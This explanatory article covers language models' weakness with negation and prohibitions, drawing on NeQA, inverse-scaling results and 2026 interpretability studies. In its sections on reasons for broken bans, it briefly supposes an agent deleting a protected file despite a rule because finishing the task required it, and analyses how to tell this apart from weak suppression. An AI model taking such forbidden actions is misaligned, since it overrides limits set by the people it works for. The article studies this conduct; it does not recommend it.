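# Language models' weakness at following negated instructions and prohibitions

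## What a prohibition asks of a language model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are given instructions in ordinary language. Many of these are prohibitions, such as not to mention a competitor, give the answer away, or delete files. Models sometimes do the forbidden thing anyway. They have a long-standing weakness with the word "not", and a model that handles "not" badly will break prohibitions even if it has no aim of its own. An observer may instead suspect defiance, meaning that the model had an aim of its own that outweighed the instruction. The difference matters because better wording can help with a weakness in negation but would do little about a model with an aim of its own.

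A *prohibition*, or ban, is an instruction that names something the model must not say or do, while a *requirement* names something it must. A *negated question*, such as "Which of these animals is not a mammal?", forbids nothing, so it tests understanding, not obedience. The *compliance rate* is the share of outputs that satisfy an instruction, and the *violation rate* is the share that do not.

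### From input to next word

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In its example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". More precisely, models predict *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until a special token ends the reply. It may always pick the most likely token, or it may draw at random according to the probabilities. If it draws at random, it picks a token with a probability of 0.05 about once in twenty tries.

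A prohibition enters this process as more input text. The model has no separate part that looks up forbidden words and removes them, though a company can add an external filter that does. Without such a filter, a prohibition can work only by changing the model's output probabilities.

A language model learns to follow instructions through training. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model's weights, its internal numbers, until it predicts billions of tokens of existing text well. This stage alone does not teach the model to follow instructions. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin give from early work on GPT, a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old was continued with another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. *Instruction tuning* continues the training on a large collection of instructions with suitable responses. In a later stage, *preference alignment*,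 developers show the model pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and training lowers the probability of the rejected one. Jurafsky and Martin remark that this stage also teaches a model what not to say. Developers can then reward answers that pass a program's checks, which may include the absence of a keyword. All of these stages change the weights, whereas a ban in the input does not change them and has an effect only while it remains there.

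The input usually opens with a *system prompt*, in which the developer sets the model's role and standing rules. Many models also write out their *reasoning* before they answer. This reasoning becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so a model can restate a ban just before answering, and may repeat the forbidden word when it does.

An *agent* is a language model that can act by calling other programs, for example to search the web or edit a file. It repeatedly reasons, acts and reads the result, and the full record of these steps is its input. Its actions are also tokens, so to obey "Do not delete files" it must assign a low probability to the tokens that spell out a delete command. Agents that write software get their rules from several sources at once. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) lists the system prompt, descriptions of tools and reusable skills, project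 files, and the user's messages.

### Inside the network

The standard design for a language model is the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in an earlier draft of the same textbook. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of 12 to 96 or more *layers*, each of which adjusts the numbers. Each layer has two main parts. *Attention* lets each position in the text draw on information from earlier positions, and the *feed-forward network* then processes each position separately.

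Attention is the only component that carries information from one position to another, so it must carry any effect of the word "not" from the instruction to the place where the answer begins. Attention can also copy earlier text. Some attention circuits, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. For example, if "vintage cars" has already appeared, a second "vintage" makes "cars" more likely.

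After the last layer, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's *logit*, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_v e^{u_v}}$$

$u_w$ is the logit of token $w$, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. If a ban lowers one token's logit by $d$ and leaves the others unchanged, it multiplies that token's odds by $e^{-d}$.

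Two methods let researchers look at the stages in between. The *logit lens*, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020), applies the final scoring step to the numbers at an earlier layer. This shows which token would score highest if the model stopped there. The view is partial because the top token at one layer may not stay on top in later layers, and the network may use information that never appears as a top token.

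*Activation patching* changes a network's internal values, whereas the logit lens only reads them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the method as overwriting some of these values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input, and observing how the output changes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter copies one internal state from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run. If the output changes to "Paris", that state was enough to change the answer. If it stays "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere. Researchers can do the same with two prompts that are identical except for a ban.

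### Not saying "Paris"

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, opens with a simple case. A user asks for the capital of France and adds: do not use the word Paris. The model could reply "the city on the Seine", or admit that it cannot answer without the word. (It could not reply "I am not allowed to say Paris", which breaks the rule while acknowledging it.)

To comply with a prohibition, the model must first understand the "not". "Use the word Paris" and "Do not use the word Paris" differ by two words but require opposite outputs. Here, "understand" means only that the model's output changes correctly when the negation is added or removed.

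The network must then still use the ban when it computes the answer. That is easy here because the ban is only a few tokens back, but an agent may have read tens of thousands of tokens of code since it last read the ban.

Finally, the probability of "Paris" has to fall a long way. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 without the ban, and the ban lowers its logit by 2. The odds drop from 19 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1, which is still a probability of 0.72. The same reduction would take a word that started at 0.10 down to 0.015. To bring "Paris" below 0.05, the ban would have to lower its logit by nearly 6. These numbers are invented, but in any model that uses softmax, a more likely forbidden answer needs a larger reduction in its logit to reach the same low probability.

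The model's *base tendency* is the probability of the forbidden thing when nothing forbids it. Rana writes this as $P_0$ and the probability under the ban as $P_1$. The difference, $P_0 - P_1$, is the *suppression*. In the invented example, suppression is 0.23 for "Paris" and 0.085 for the unlikely word, even though the ban lowered both logits by the same amount. Comparisons of suppression are therefore fair only between cases with a similar base tendency.

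A model can thus interpret a negation correctly and still break the ban. Rana distinguishes comprehending a negative instruction from complying with it, and notes that earlier work on negation mostly measured comprehension. If the ban lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.95 to 0.72, the instruction has clearly registered, but most replies will still contain the word. A requirement such as "Use the word Paris" is easier in this respect because it calls for a word the model was already likely to produce.

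### Five reasons for a broken ban

If "Paris" appears despite the ban, the model may have misread the negation, treating the instruction as if "not" were missing or applied to another part of the sentence. The ban may also have primed the model to say "Paris", since mentioning a word can make it more likely in the output. Or the suppression may have been too weak, as in the arithmetic above, where the ban made "Paris" less likely but the word was too likely to begin with. Priming and suppression can happen at the same time, and $P_1$ measures only their net effect.

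The model may also have lost track of the instruction. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) lists input length and instruction complexity as conditions under which adherence weakens. Some agent software also shortens old parts of the record to save space, which can remove a rule.

The remaining possibility is that the model followed another aim, in a broad sense of the word. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same behaviour can come from trying to follow ambiguous instructions, from playing a role that the text suggests, from a habit, rewarded in training, of finishing the task, or from a genuine internal goal. Only a genuine goal comes close to what people usually mean by defiance. An agent that deletes a protected file because it cannot complete the task otherwise may just be acting on the habit of finishing tasks.

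### Comparisons that separate the reasons

A violation rate alone is not enough to determine which of these explanations is right. Two models might each write a forbidden word in 20 percent of their replies, even though without the ban one would write it in 95 percent and the other in 5 percent. The ban would then have removed most of the behaviour in the first model and quadrupled it in the second. A perfect score can also mislead because, as Huang and colleagues observe, an agent that obeys a rule "may simply have been going to do that anyway."

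Huang and colleagues repeat tasks without the rule to see what the agent does by default, and report a separate score for rules that go against that default. They also exclude a rule from the count when the task gave no opportunity to judge it, since an agent that never had reason to touch a file, for example, has not shown that it will respect a ban on deleting it.

Comparing runs with and without a ban shows what the instruction changed, but not whether its negative form caused the violations. To test that, researchers use *matched wordings*, two or more phrasings that require the same output. "Do not write any letter in lower case" and "Write every letter as a capital" accept and reject exactly the same texts, so a difference in compliance must come from the phrasing. The excess fraction is the share of violations that disappears under the positive wording. Some bans have no equivalent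 positive wording. "Do not use the word Paris" permits any reply without that word, while a positive version such as "Identify the city by its river" permits far fewer. For bans on single words, researchers therefore have to rely mostly on the comparison with no ban.

The last comparison tests understanding separately, by asking the model in a fresh run whether the reply "Paris" would break the rule. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) give a model the same input under two instructions, for instance to choose the correct option in a multiple-choice question and to choose an incorrect one. They count a failure to follow the unusual instruction only on questions that the model got right under the ordinary one, which keeps lack of ability out of the failure rate. The same method applied to bans would count violations only where the model has shown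 that it can read the ban. Passing this test is still limited evidence, because a model that interprets a rule correctly when asked about it may process the rule differently while writing an answer.

The five reasons predict different results:

| Reason for the broken ban | Compared with no ban | Compared with a matched positive wording | Separate test of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation misread | Little or no fall in the forbidden output, perhaps a rise | Fewer violations under the positive wording | Fails |
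| Naming primed the act | A rise, if priming outweighs suppression | Fewer violations, provided the positive wording leaves the forbidden thing unnamed | Passes |
| Suppression too weak | A fall, but too small | Similar if the base tendency is the obstacle; fewer violations if the negative form pushes less hard | Passes |
| Instruction lost from view | A fall that fades as the ban recedes | Similar | Passes next to the ban, may fail far from it |
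| Another aim | Little fall where the ban blocks the aim | Similar | Passes |

Weak suppression and another aim are the hardest two explanations to tell apart. In both cases the model can read the rule, a positive wording may not help, and violations continue. A researcher can vary what breaking the rule achieves, for example by giving an agent one task that requires deleting a protected file and another that does not. More deletions in the first task would not distinguish the explanations, because an agent with a use for deletion would delete more often even without a rule, and a weak ban would then fail more often too. The researcher therefore also needs to run both tasks without the ban. If the deletion rates without the ban were the same, but the ban reduced deletions less in the first task than in the second, that would be evidence for another aim. It would still not show whether the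 aim was a goal or the habit of finishing tasks that Gupta and colleagues describe.

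## NeQA and the finding that larger models did worse on "not"

### Birds cannot fly

Researchers tested whether language models misread negation several years before ChatGPT. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) took sentences with a blank, such as "Birds can ___", and inserted a negation to make "Birds cannot ___". BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, ranked "fly" first for both. It rated "fly" slightly more likely after "cannot" (log probability −0.3) than after "can" (−0.5).

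Kassner and Schütze made 42,867 negated sentences and tested five models on them. A model that understands negation should rarely rank the same word first for a sentence and its negation. On the largest group, 20,006 facts, the larger of two BERT models did so 45 percent of the time, and a version of the older model ELMo 89 percent.

Researchers suspected that negated sentences were too rare in the training text, so they trained a BERT model from scratch to fill in blanks in artificial sentences, half of them negated. It memorised these sentences but did badly on new ones, so rarity cannot be the whole explanation. They then trained the same model to label sentences as true or false, and it classified every new sentence correctly. The network was therefore able to learn negation, but it had not done so by filling in blanks.

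Another of their experiments put a misleading word before the sentence, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", and BERT filled in "talk". NeQA, the test that made the problem well known, later used these misleading words, or *misprimes*, as answer options.

### Asking for the wrong answer

By 2022 the largest models had hundreds of billions of parameters (the weights that training adjusts), and on most tasks larger models did better. Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) tested whether this held for negation in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* They took nine datasets, three each for commonsense reasoning, sentence completion and question answering, and wrote two prompts for each. One pair was "Generate the correct answer to the following question" and "Generate the incorrect answer to the following question", and others contrasted "appropriate" with "inappropriate" or "natural" with "unnatural".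 None of the nine negated prompts contains the word "not", although Jang and colleagues present them as telling a model not to do something. Each prompt requires a kind of output rather than prohibiting one.

The experiments used 300 examples per dataset and two families of pretrained models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Larger models scored higher on the original prompts and lower on the negated ones. A decline in performance as models grow is called *inverse scaling*. The average of the two scores stayed at about 50 percent on every task.

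That average explains the trend. A model that picks the same option under both instructions is right under exactly one of them, so its average is always 50 percent. As its accuracy on the original prompts rises, its accuracy on the negated prompts falls by the same amount.

Jang and colleagues then tried several remedies:

- **Instruction training.** InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, did slightly better, but its larger versions still did worse than its smaller ones. The same was true of T0, another instruction-trained model.
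- **Examples in the prompt.** These raised the average clearly above 50 percent only for the largest GPT-3 model on question answering.
- **Fine-tuning on negated prompts.** Small OPT models improved on negated prompts but got worse on the originals, and the average stayed near 50 percent. The fine-tuning used only negated prompts, so a model could do well by always giving a wrong answer, without reading the instruction.

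For comparison, three 13-year-olds answered 100 items from each of three tasks, half with original prompts and half with negated ones. The best method scored an average of 31.3 percentage points lower than they did. Three children are a small sample, but their scores show that the instructions were understandable.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In the same year, a public contest offered money for tasks on which larger models did worse. It ran from June 27 to October 27, according to *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that it drew 99 submissions. The organisers awarded eleven third prizes and no higher ones, partly because many of the tasks did too little to demonstrate real-world consequences.

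NeQA, by Zhengping Zhou and Yuhui Zhang, was one of the winners in the first round. The contest version had 300 two-choice questions, which were made by adding "not" after "is" in existing questions. In one example, the model must complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". Kassner and Schütze had used the same sentence, with "pigeon" as the misprime. People who answered a sample of the questions for the organisers agreed with the official answers 98 percent of the time.

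Random guessing would score 50 percent on NeQA, and small models scored close to that. Many larger models scored below 50 percent, including GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and all the Anthropic models tested. Accuracy began to fall at roughly 10²² training operations, about the number used to train the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

A model that didn't understand the questions would score near 50 percent. To score far below that, it must know that a beagle is a dog and then choose "dog". McKenzie and colleagues call answering the question without "not" a *distractor task*, meaning an easier task that resembles the real one and that a model learns first. Small models can do neither task, and medium-sized models do the distractor task well. This explanation implies that models able to do the real task should score higher again, giving a *U-shaped* trend in which scores fall with size and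 then rise.

### How the trend depended on the prompt

*Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) presented the full NeQA dataset of 1,718 questions, of which 1,218 come from Kassner and Schütze's data. In that data, for example, "Child wants?" has the answer "love" and the misprime "marriage". In NeQA, the question becomes "Child does not want?" with the options "love" and "marriage", and "marriage" counts as correct. The other 500 questions come from OpenBookQA, a science quiz, and use several kinds of negation, including "isn't", "cannot", "not because", prefixes such as "un-", and an added instruction to choose the wrong answer.

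Some items have strange answer options, such as "The capital of Azerbaijan is not?", where the options are "baku" and "kidnapped" and the correct answer is "kidnapped". A model might avoid that option just because it makes an odd sentence. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-3 by varying how plausible the correct option was, and found little effect on the trend.

The main experiments used 100 questions from the parts of the dataset where larger models clearly did better on the versions without negation. This made the trends easier to see, but the sample exaggerates how steep the trends are for negated questions in general. With 100 questions, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

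They tested 17 models from four families. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the two OpenAI families under four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters | Trend | Instruction-trained GPT-3: four sizes, then two later versions | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 54, 54, 36, 33 | Inverse | 61, 53, 48, 31, 56, 71 | U-shaped |
| With example questions and answers | 51, 55, 51, 22 | Inverse | 52, 44, 45, 9, 79, 80 | U-shaped |
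| With a hint | 55, 47, 35, 51 | U-shaped | 54, 51, 48, 49, 88, 86 | U-shaped |
| With worked reasoning | 48, 48, 53, 65 | Positive | 34, 45, 47, 89, 98, 98 | Positive |

The hint was an instruction to choose the wrong answer to the original question if there was a negation. The prompts with worked reasoning gave more help, with three solved examples that each answered the question without its negation and then chose the other option. The high scores in the last row therefore show that large models could follow a procedure for handling negation when a prompt supplied one. They are weaker evidence about whether a model would handle "not" correctly without help.

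Examples that gave only questions and answers often lowered accuracy. The fourth instruction-trained model, text-davinci-001, fell from 31 to 9 percent. Since there were only two options, it chose the answer to the question without the negation 91 percent of the time. Citing earlier work, Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn the format of an answer from such examples more than the rule behind it.

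The other two families, Cohere and Jurassic, also scored lower at larger sizes when given only the question. With worked reasoning, Cohere's scores rose from 47 to 75 percent. Zhang and colleagues class Jurassic's trend with worked reasoning as positive too, but its scores of 49, 53 and 51 are indistinguishable from guessing.

The U-shape in the instruction-trained family may not be due to size alone. When the prompt contained only the question, accuracy fell steadily from 61 to 31 percent over the first four models, then rose to 56 percent with text-davinci-002 and 71 percent with text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained these later versions differently and has not published their sizes, so the improvement may have come from the training rather than from scale.

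### Why a better model can score lower

Zhang and colleagues explain the trends by splitting NeQA into two skills, answering the plain question and understanding the negation. Let $q$ be the chance that a model knows the answer to the plain question, and $n$ the chance that it applies the negation. With two options, it can be right in two ways. It can know the plain answer and switch to the other option, or it can have the plain answer wrong and fail to switch. If the two skills are independent, its accuracy $A$ is

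$$A = qn + (1-q)(1-n)$$

Suppose a model applies the negation only a tenth of the time, so $n = 0.1$. If it guesses on plain questions ($q = 0.5$), it scores 50 percent on negated ones. If it improves to $q = 0.9$, its score on negated questions falls to 18 percent:

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

With $n = 0.9$, the same improvement in $q$ raises the score from 50 to 82 percent. The general rule is easier to see in another form of the equation:

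$$A - \tfrac{1}{2} = 2\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(n - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When $n$ is below one half, knowing more lowers the score. When $n$ is above one half, knowing more raises it.

This produces a U-shape if $q$ rises steadily with scale while $n$ stays low for a long time and then jumps. Zhang and colleagues measured both skills separately. On plain questions, the four GPT-3 models scored 44, 47, 61 and 76 percent. To test understanding of negation, they showed each model pairs of sentences such as "Child wants love" and "Child does not want love" and asked whether they were the same or different. The first four instruction-trained models scored close to chance, at 63, 49, 50 and 51 percent. The next two scored 95 and 99 percent.

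The formula can also be solved for $n$ to estimate how often each model applied the negation when given only the question. The published scores give an $n$ of about 0.17 for the largest GPT-3, 0.25 for text-davinci-001, 0.57 for text-davinci-002 and 0.73 for text-davinci-003. These estimates rise in the expected order, but the last two are much lower than the sentence comparison suggests. If text-davinci-003 had applied negation as reliably as it recognised it, it would have scored 93 percent on NeQA according to the formula, but it scored 71. For text-davinci-002, the predicted score is 85 percent and the actual score was 56.

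Zhang and colleagues intended the split to explain the shape of the curves, not to predict exact scores. Still, the gap means that these models could nearly always tell a negated sentence from a plain one, yet often answered the negated question as if it were plain. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) similarly reports internal responses to negation in more recent models that did not carry through to the output.

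To investigate why $n$ jumps, Zhang and colleagues ran a small simulation. They trained GPT-2 models of several sizes on text that judged things good or bad, and varied how many of the judgements contained "not". When 0.01 percent did, larger models did worse on negated sentences. At 0.1 percent the trend was U-shaped, and at 1 percent larger models did better throughout. Training for longer on the same data had a similar effect. They think training reduces errors on common sentences first and on rare ones, such as negated sentences, later. That fits Kassner and Schütze's suspicion about rarity, although GPT-2 is a small model and the added sentences were all alike.

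### A retest with larger models

If inverse scaling came from a distractor task, a large enough model should overcome it. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* by running all eleven prize-winning tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, six became U-shaped, and one improved with size throughout.

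Wei and colleagues count the negation task among the six, but its recovery was partial:

| Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| One example with its answer | 53.7 | 54.7 | 32.7 | 61.7 |
| The same example with worked reasoning | 53.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 89.0 |
| "Let's think step by step", no example | not tested | 50.0 | 33.7 | 35.3 |

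Given only the question, the largest model, with 540 billion parameters, reversed the downward trend. It scored 11 points higher than the 62-billion model but still below chance. McKenzie and colleagues point out that it also scored below the smallest model, though with 300 questions that 3.7-point difference could be luck.

The prompt affected accuracy more than model size did. Adding one example with worked reasoning raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy from 40 to 89 percent, but it scored only 35 percent when told to think step by step without an example. Unlike many current models, PaLM had not been trained to reason before answering, so the 35 percent score is weak evidence of how those models would do with the same prompt.

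### Results since 2023

Later studies disagree on whether larger models handle negation worse. In a 2023 study summarised in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Truong and colleagues tested GPT-neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks. Larger models did no better or did worse, and only instruction training eased the problem. In *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem*, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues built pairs of examples in four languages, with each pair differing in negation, and found that larger models may handle negation better.

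The U-shape has also appeared outside NeQA. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an ordinary exam question that asks where heat "doesn't flow from". Smaller models tended to favour the option that would be right without "doesn't". The negation was already in the original question, so the failure is not just a product of NeQA's artificial wording.

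*NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to questions about images, testing 20 models on 7,379 two-choice items. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 92.2 percent on the plain questions and 72.7 percent on the negated ones. By the formula, these scores give an $n$ of about 0.77, close to the estimate for text-davinci-003. Zhang and colleagues report only a hint of a U-shaped trend with model size.

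*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran nine of the prize tasks on three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. Scores mostly stayed flat or rose as the models reasoned for longer. The experiment varied the length of the reasoning, so it does not show whether larger models do better or worse.

In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) tested two small Llama 3.2 models on NeQA without giving them examples. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 38 percent and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 63 percent, nearly twice the 33 percent that Zhang and colleagues recorded for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Tan and Blanco then trained the models to predict whether the next sentence in a text would contain a negation, which raised the best scores to 45 and 73 percent. Similar training without the focus on negation, used as a control, raised the larger model's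 score to 67 percent, so some of its gain may have come from extra training of any kind.

These scores don't show how the largest models of 2026 would do on NeQA. On a different test, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that larger versions of Google's Gemma 3 changed their answers more often when questions were negated, from 39 percent of the time at 4 billion parameters to 63 percent at 27 billion.

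### From negated questions to bans

NeQA tests question answering rather than obedience, but its results are useful for judging whether a model that appears defiant is acting deliberately. Text-davinci-001 chose the excluded answer, such as calling a beagle "not a type of dog", 91 times out of 100. This looked deliberate because guessing would have produced about 50 such answers. But the same model answered 89 percent of questions correctly when the prompt included worked reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with an aim of giving excluded answers, whereas a failure to apply "not" explains both results.

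The same failure could make a ban backfire. An agent that ignores "not" in "Do not delete the log files" would treat the ban as a request to delete them, and an agent better at following instructions would delete them more reliably. McKenzie and colleagues warn that models would be harder to control if asking them to avoid a side effect made it more likely. NeQA does not measure how often this happens. Its questions have two options, so a model that ignores "not" will choose the wrong one whenever it knows the answer to the question without "not". An agent told not to delete files usually has many other things it could do, so 18 percent accuracy on negated questions does not mean that agents would violate 82 percent of bans.

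The downward trend is also a poor guide to current models. It was clearest in models from 2020 to 2022 that had only been pretrained and had to answer without reasoning first. Scores recovered with newer instruction training and with step-by-step reasoning. Current chatbots and agents generally have instruction training and often reason before they answer, so NeQA gives no good reason to expect a larger new model to violate more prohibitions than its predecessor.

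## "What is not the capital of Spain?" and other tests of 2026 models

NeQA offered each model two answers to choose between. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Jongwook Yoon, Jongwon Lim and colleagues at Seoul National University instead asked open-ended questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be correct. The eight models they tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, often answered "Madrid".

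### The same question with and without "not"

Yoon and colleagues built pairs of questions that differ only in a negation. They drew the questions from six existing benchmarks: PopQA and RippleEdits, which test factual knowledge; PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds, which require reasoning about invented people; and GQA and PTR, which contain questions about pictures. They used grammatical rules to add "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each question, so that "What is the capital of India?" became "What isn't the capital of India?" or "What is by no means the capital of India?" RippleEdits uses unfinished sentences instead of questions, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not".

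The rules produced 126,756 pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna checked each one for grammar, for ambiguity, and for whether the negation applied to the whole question. The researchers discarded the 17 percent that failed a check, leaving 105,048. Most of the failures involved "never", because "What is never the capital of India?" can be read as a question about all of history. More than half of the "never" questions failed.

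Each model answered the two versions in separate runs. The researchers kept only the cases where the model answered the plain version correctly. This matters because, as Kim, Koo and Lim point out in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, a wrong answer to a negated question may come from missing knowledge rather than from the negation. The researchers then counted how often the model gave a different answer to the negated version, a share they call the *answer change rate*.

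Llama and OLMo cannot process pictures, so their published averages cover only the four text benchmarks. To make the comparison fairer, the middle column below averages every model's published rates over those four. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Plain questions correct | Answer changed, text benchmarks | Answer changed, all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 28.9 | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
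| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 42.4 | 48.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 45.5 | 47.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 46.0 | – |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 52.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 54.8 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 56.5 | 62.6 |

Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a correct answer about 40 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna about 52 percent. When models changed their answer, 87 to 98 percent of the new answers were of the right kind, such as another city.

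More capable models do not always change their answers more often. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, changed its answers more often than either commercial model, although it got fewer plain questions right. The rates also vary a lot between benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 changed 74 percent of its answers on GQA but 35 percent on SynthWorlds. The averages give SynthWorlds, which has 840 of the 105,048 pairs, the same weight as PopQA, which has 37,426.

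### Is "Madrid" a mistake?

People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so someone who received the question in a message might assume it contained a typo and reply "Madrid". A model that did the same might understand "not" but would still fail the test.

The quality checks did not address this. GPT-5.6 Luna was instructed to judge "grammaticality, not naturalness or pragmatic plausibility," and three of the researchers reviewed a sample of 240 questions by the same criteria. Nobody answered the questions as a human comparison, so it is unknown how often people would also say "Madrid." The published rates also average over the four forms of negation. A separate rate for "by no means" would be informative because people don't type that phrase by accident.

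The way the models were prompted also matters. Yoon and colleagues print the full prompts for the judge that scored the answers, but not the prompt for the models under test. A model told to reply with a single name cannot say "any city other than Madrid" or ask what the user meant. Yoon and colleagues also do not report whether the two commercial models reasoned before answering. The open models apparently did not, because the analysis of their internal workings treats the answer as starting right after the question. Step-by-step reasoning helped a great deal on NeQA, so rates for immediate answers may be a poor guide to how a model performs when it reasons first.

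The scoring looks sound. GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether two answers meant the same thing, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges in 98 percent of sampled cases. It was an odd choice because it was also one of the models under test, but the task is easy.

In the formula for NeQA, $n$ was the chance that a model applies the negation. The answer change rate estimates the same quantity more directly. For text-davinci-003, a model from 2022, the NeQA scores implied an $n$ of about 0.73, which is higher than any rate in the table. This doesn't establish that models have got worse, because NeQA displays an alternative next to the excluded answer, which makes the question look deliberate and means the model doesn't have to generate an alternative itself.

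### Confidence and favourite answers

Yoon and colleagues found that the open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it on the plain question. They measured confidence by the average log probability of the answer's tokens. The pattern is clear in the average over six models, but its strength and shape vary by model.

This result makes more sense if negation pushes against the original answer with roughly fixed strength. The answers with the largest leads would then stay ahead, as with a ban on a likely word. One would expect the opposite result if a model looked up the right answer and then ruled it out, because someone certain that Madrid is the capital should find it easy to exclude Madrid.

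However, the typing-error explanation predicts the same pattern, because a negated question looks more like a typo when the fact is better known.

The researchers also noticed that each model has favourite answers to negated questions, a tendency they call *negation bias*. For example, a model might repeatedly say "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of various countries, which is wrong only when the question is about France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also the favourite. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 34 percent of the time when the two matched and 53 percent when they differed.

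Part of this difference comes from how the researchers defined the favourite. It is the most common answer to the negated questions in a group, counting repeats, so an answer that a model often repeats can become the favourite for that reason alone. The models' internals provide better evidence for the bias.

### How Gemma turns "Madrid" into "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues examined four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. For this part they used only questions on which the model had successfully changed its answer, for example from "Madrid" to "Paris".

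The researchers first traced how the effect of "not" reaches the last token of the question, where the model starts to form its answer. Using activation patching, they replaced what one group of words passes to another through attention with the values from the plain question, which lacks "not". They then measured how far the balance between "Paris" and "Madrid" moved back towards its state in the plain question, with 100 percent meaning that the negation was completely cancelled. Patching the direct route from "not" to the last token had almost no effect, at 1.3 percent. Patching the route from "not" to the words that define the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", had an effect of 15.1 percent, which peaked in layers 8 to 11. Patching the routes from those words to the last token had the most effect in layers 22 to 25, at 21.9 percent. The effect of "not" therefore seems to reach the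 last token mainly through the words that define the kind of answer.

Negation changes the model's internal state at the last token in much the same direction whatever the question is about. The average similarity to the mean change reached 0.85, where 1 would be an identical direction. The researchers call this shared change the *negation signal*. Because it is similar for questions with different answers, it cannot by itself specify an answer such as "Paris". It seems to act as a general instruction to later layers to produce a different answer.

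Three things then happen in those layers, according to their account:

- **Weaker retrieval of the original answer.** Attention in each layer consists of several parallel units called *heads*. Some heads look at words such as "Spain", from which the model recalls "Madrid". One head in layer 31 gave those words 36 percent of its attention in the plain question and 9 percent in the negated one.
- **Stronger retrieval of the category.** Other heads pay more attention to words such as "the capital of". The logit lens shows that their output favours many answers of the right kind without picking one.
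- **Promotion of a favoured alternative.** Certain neurons in the feed-forward networks raise particular candidates, such as "Paris". They tend to favour the same candidates within a category even when the original answers differ, which is the stronger evidence for negation bias.

To test whether these components cause the change, the researchers reset them to their values from the plain question while the model processed the negated one. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B in percent. When the researchers reran the negated questions without intervening, the original answer returned 4.6 percent of the time.

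| Change undone | Original answer returned | Shift towards the plain question | Same shift with randomly chosen components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation signal, layer 24 | 41.8 | 24.6 | – |
| Five attention heads | 37.4 | 21.4 | 2.1 |
| 256 neurons | 43.6 | 24.7 | 0.1 |
| The heads and the neurons | 56.3 | 35.2 | 2.2 |

In a further experiment, removing the signal on factual questions brought back the original answer 57 percent of the time. The figure fell to 17 percent when the researchers removed the signal but set the selected heads and neurons to the values they normally have under negation. Most of the signal's effect on the answer therefore passes through these few components.

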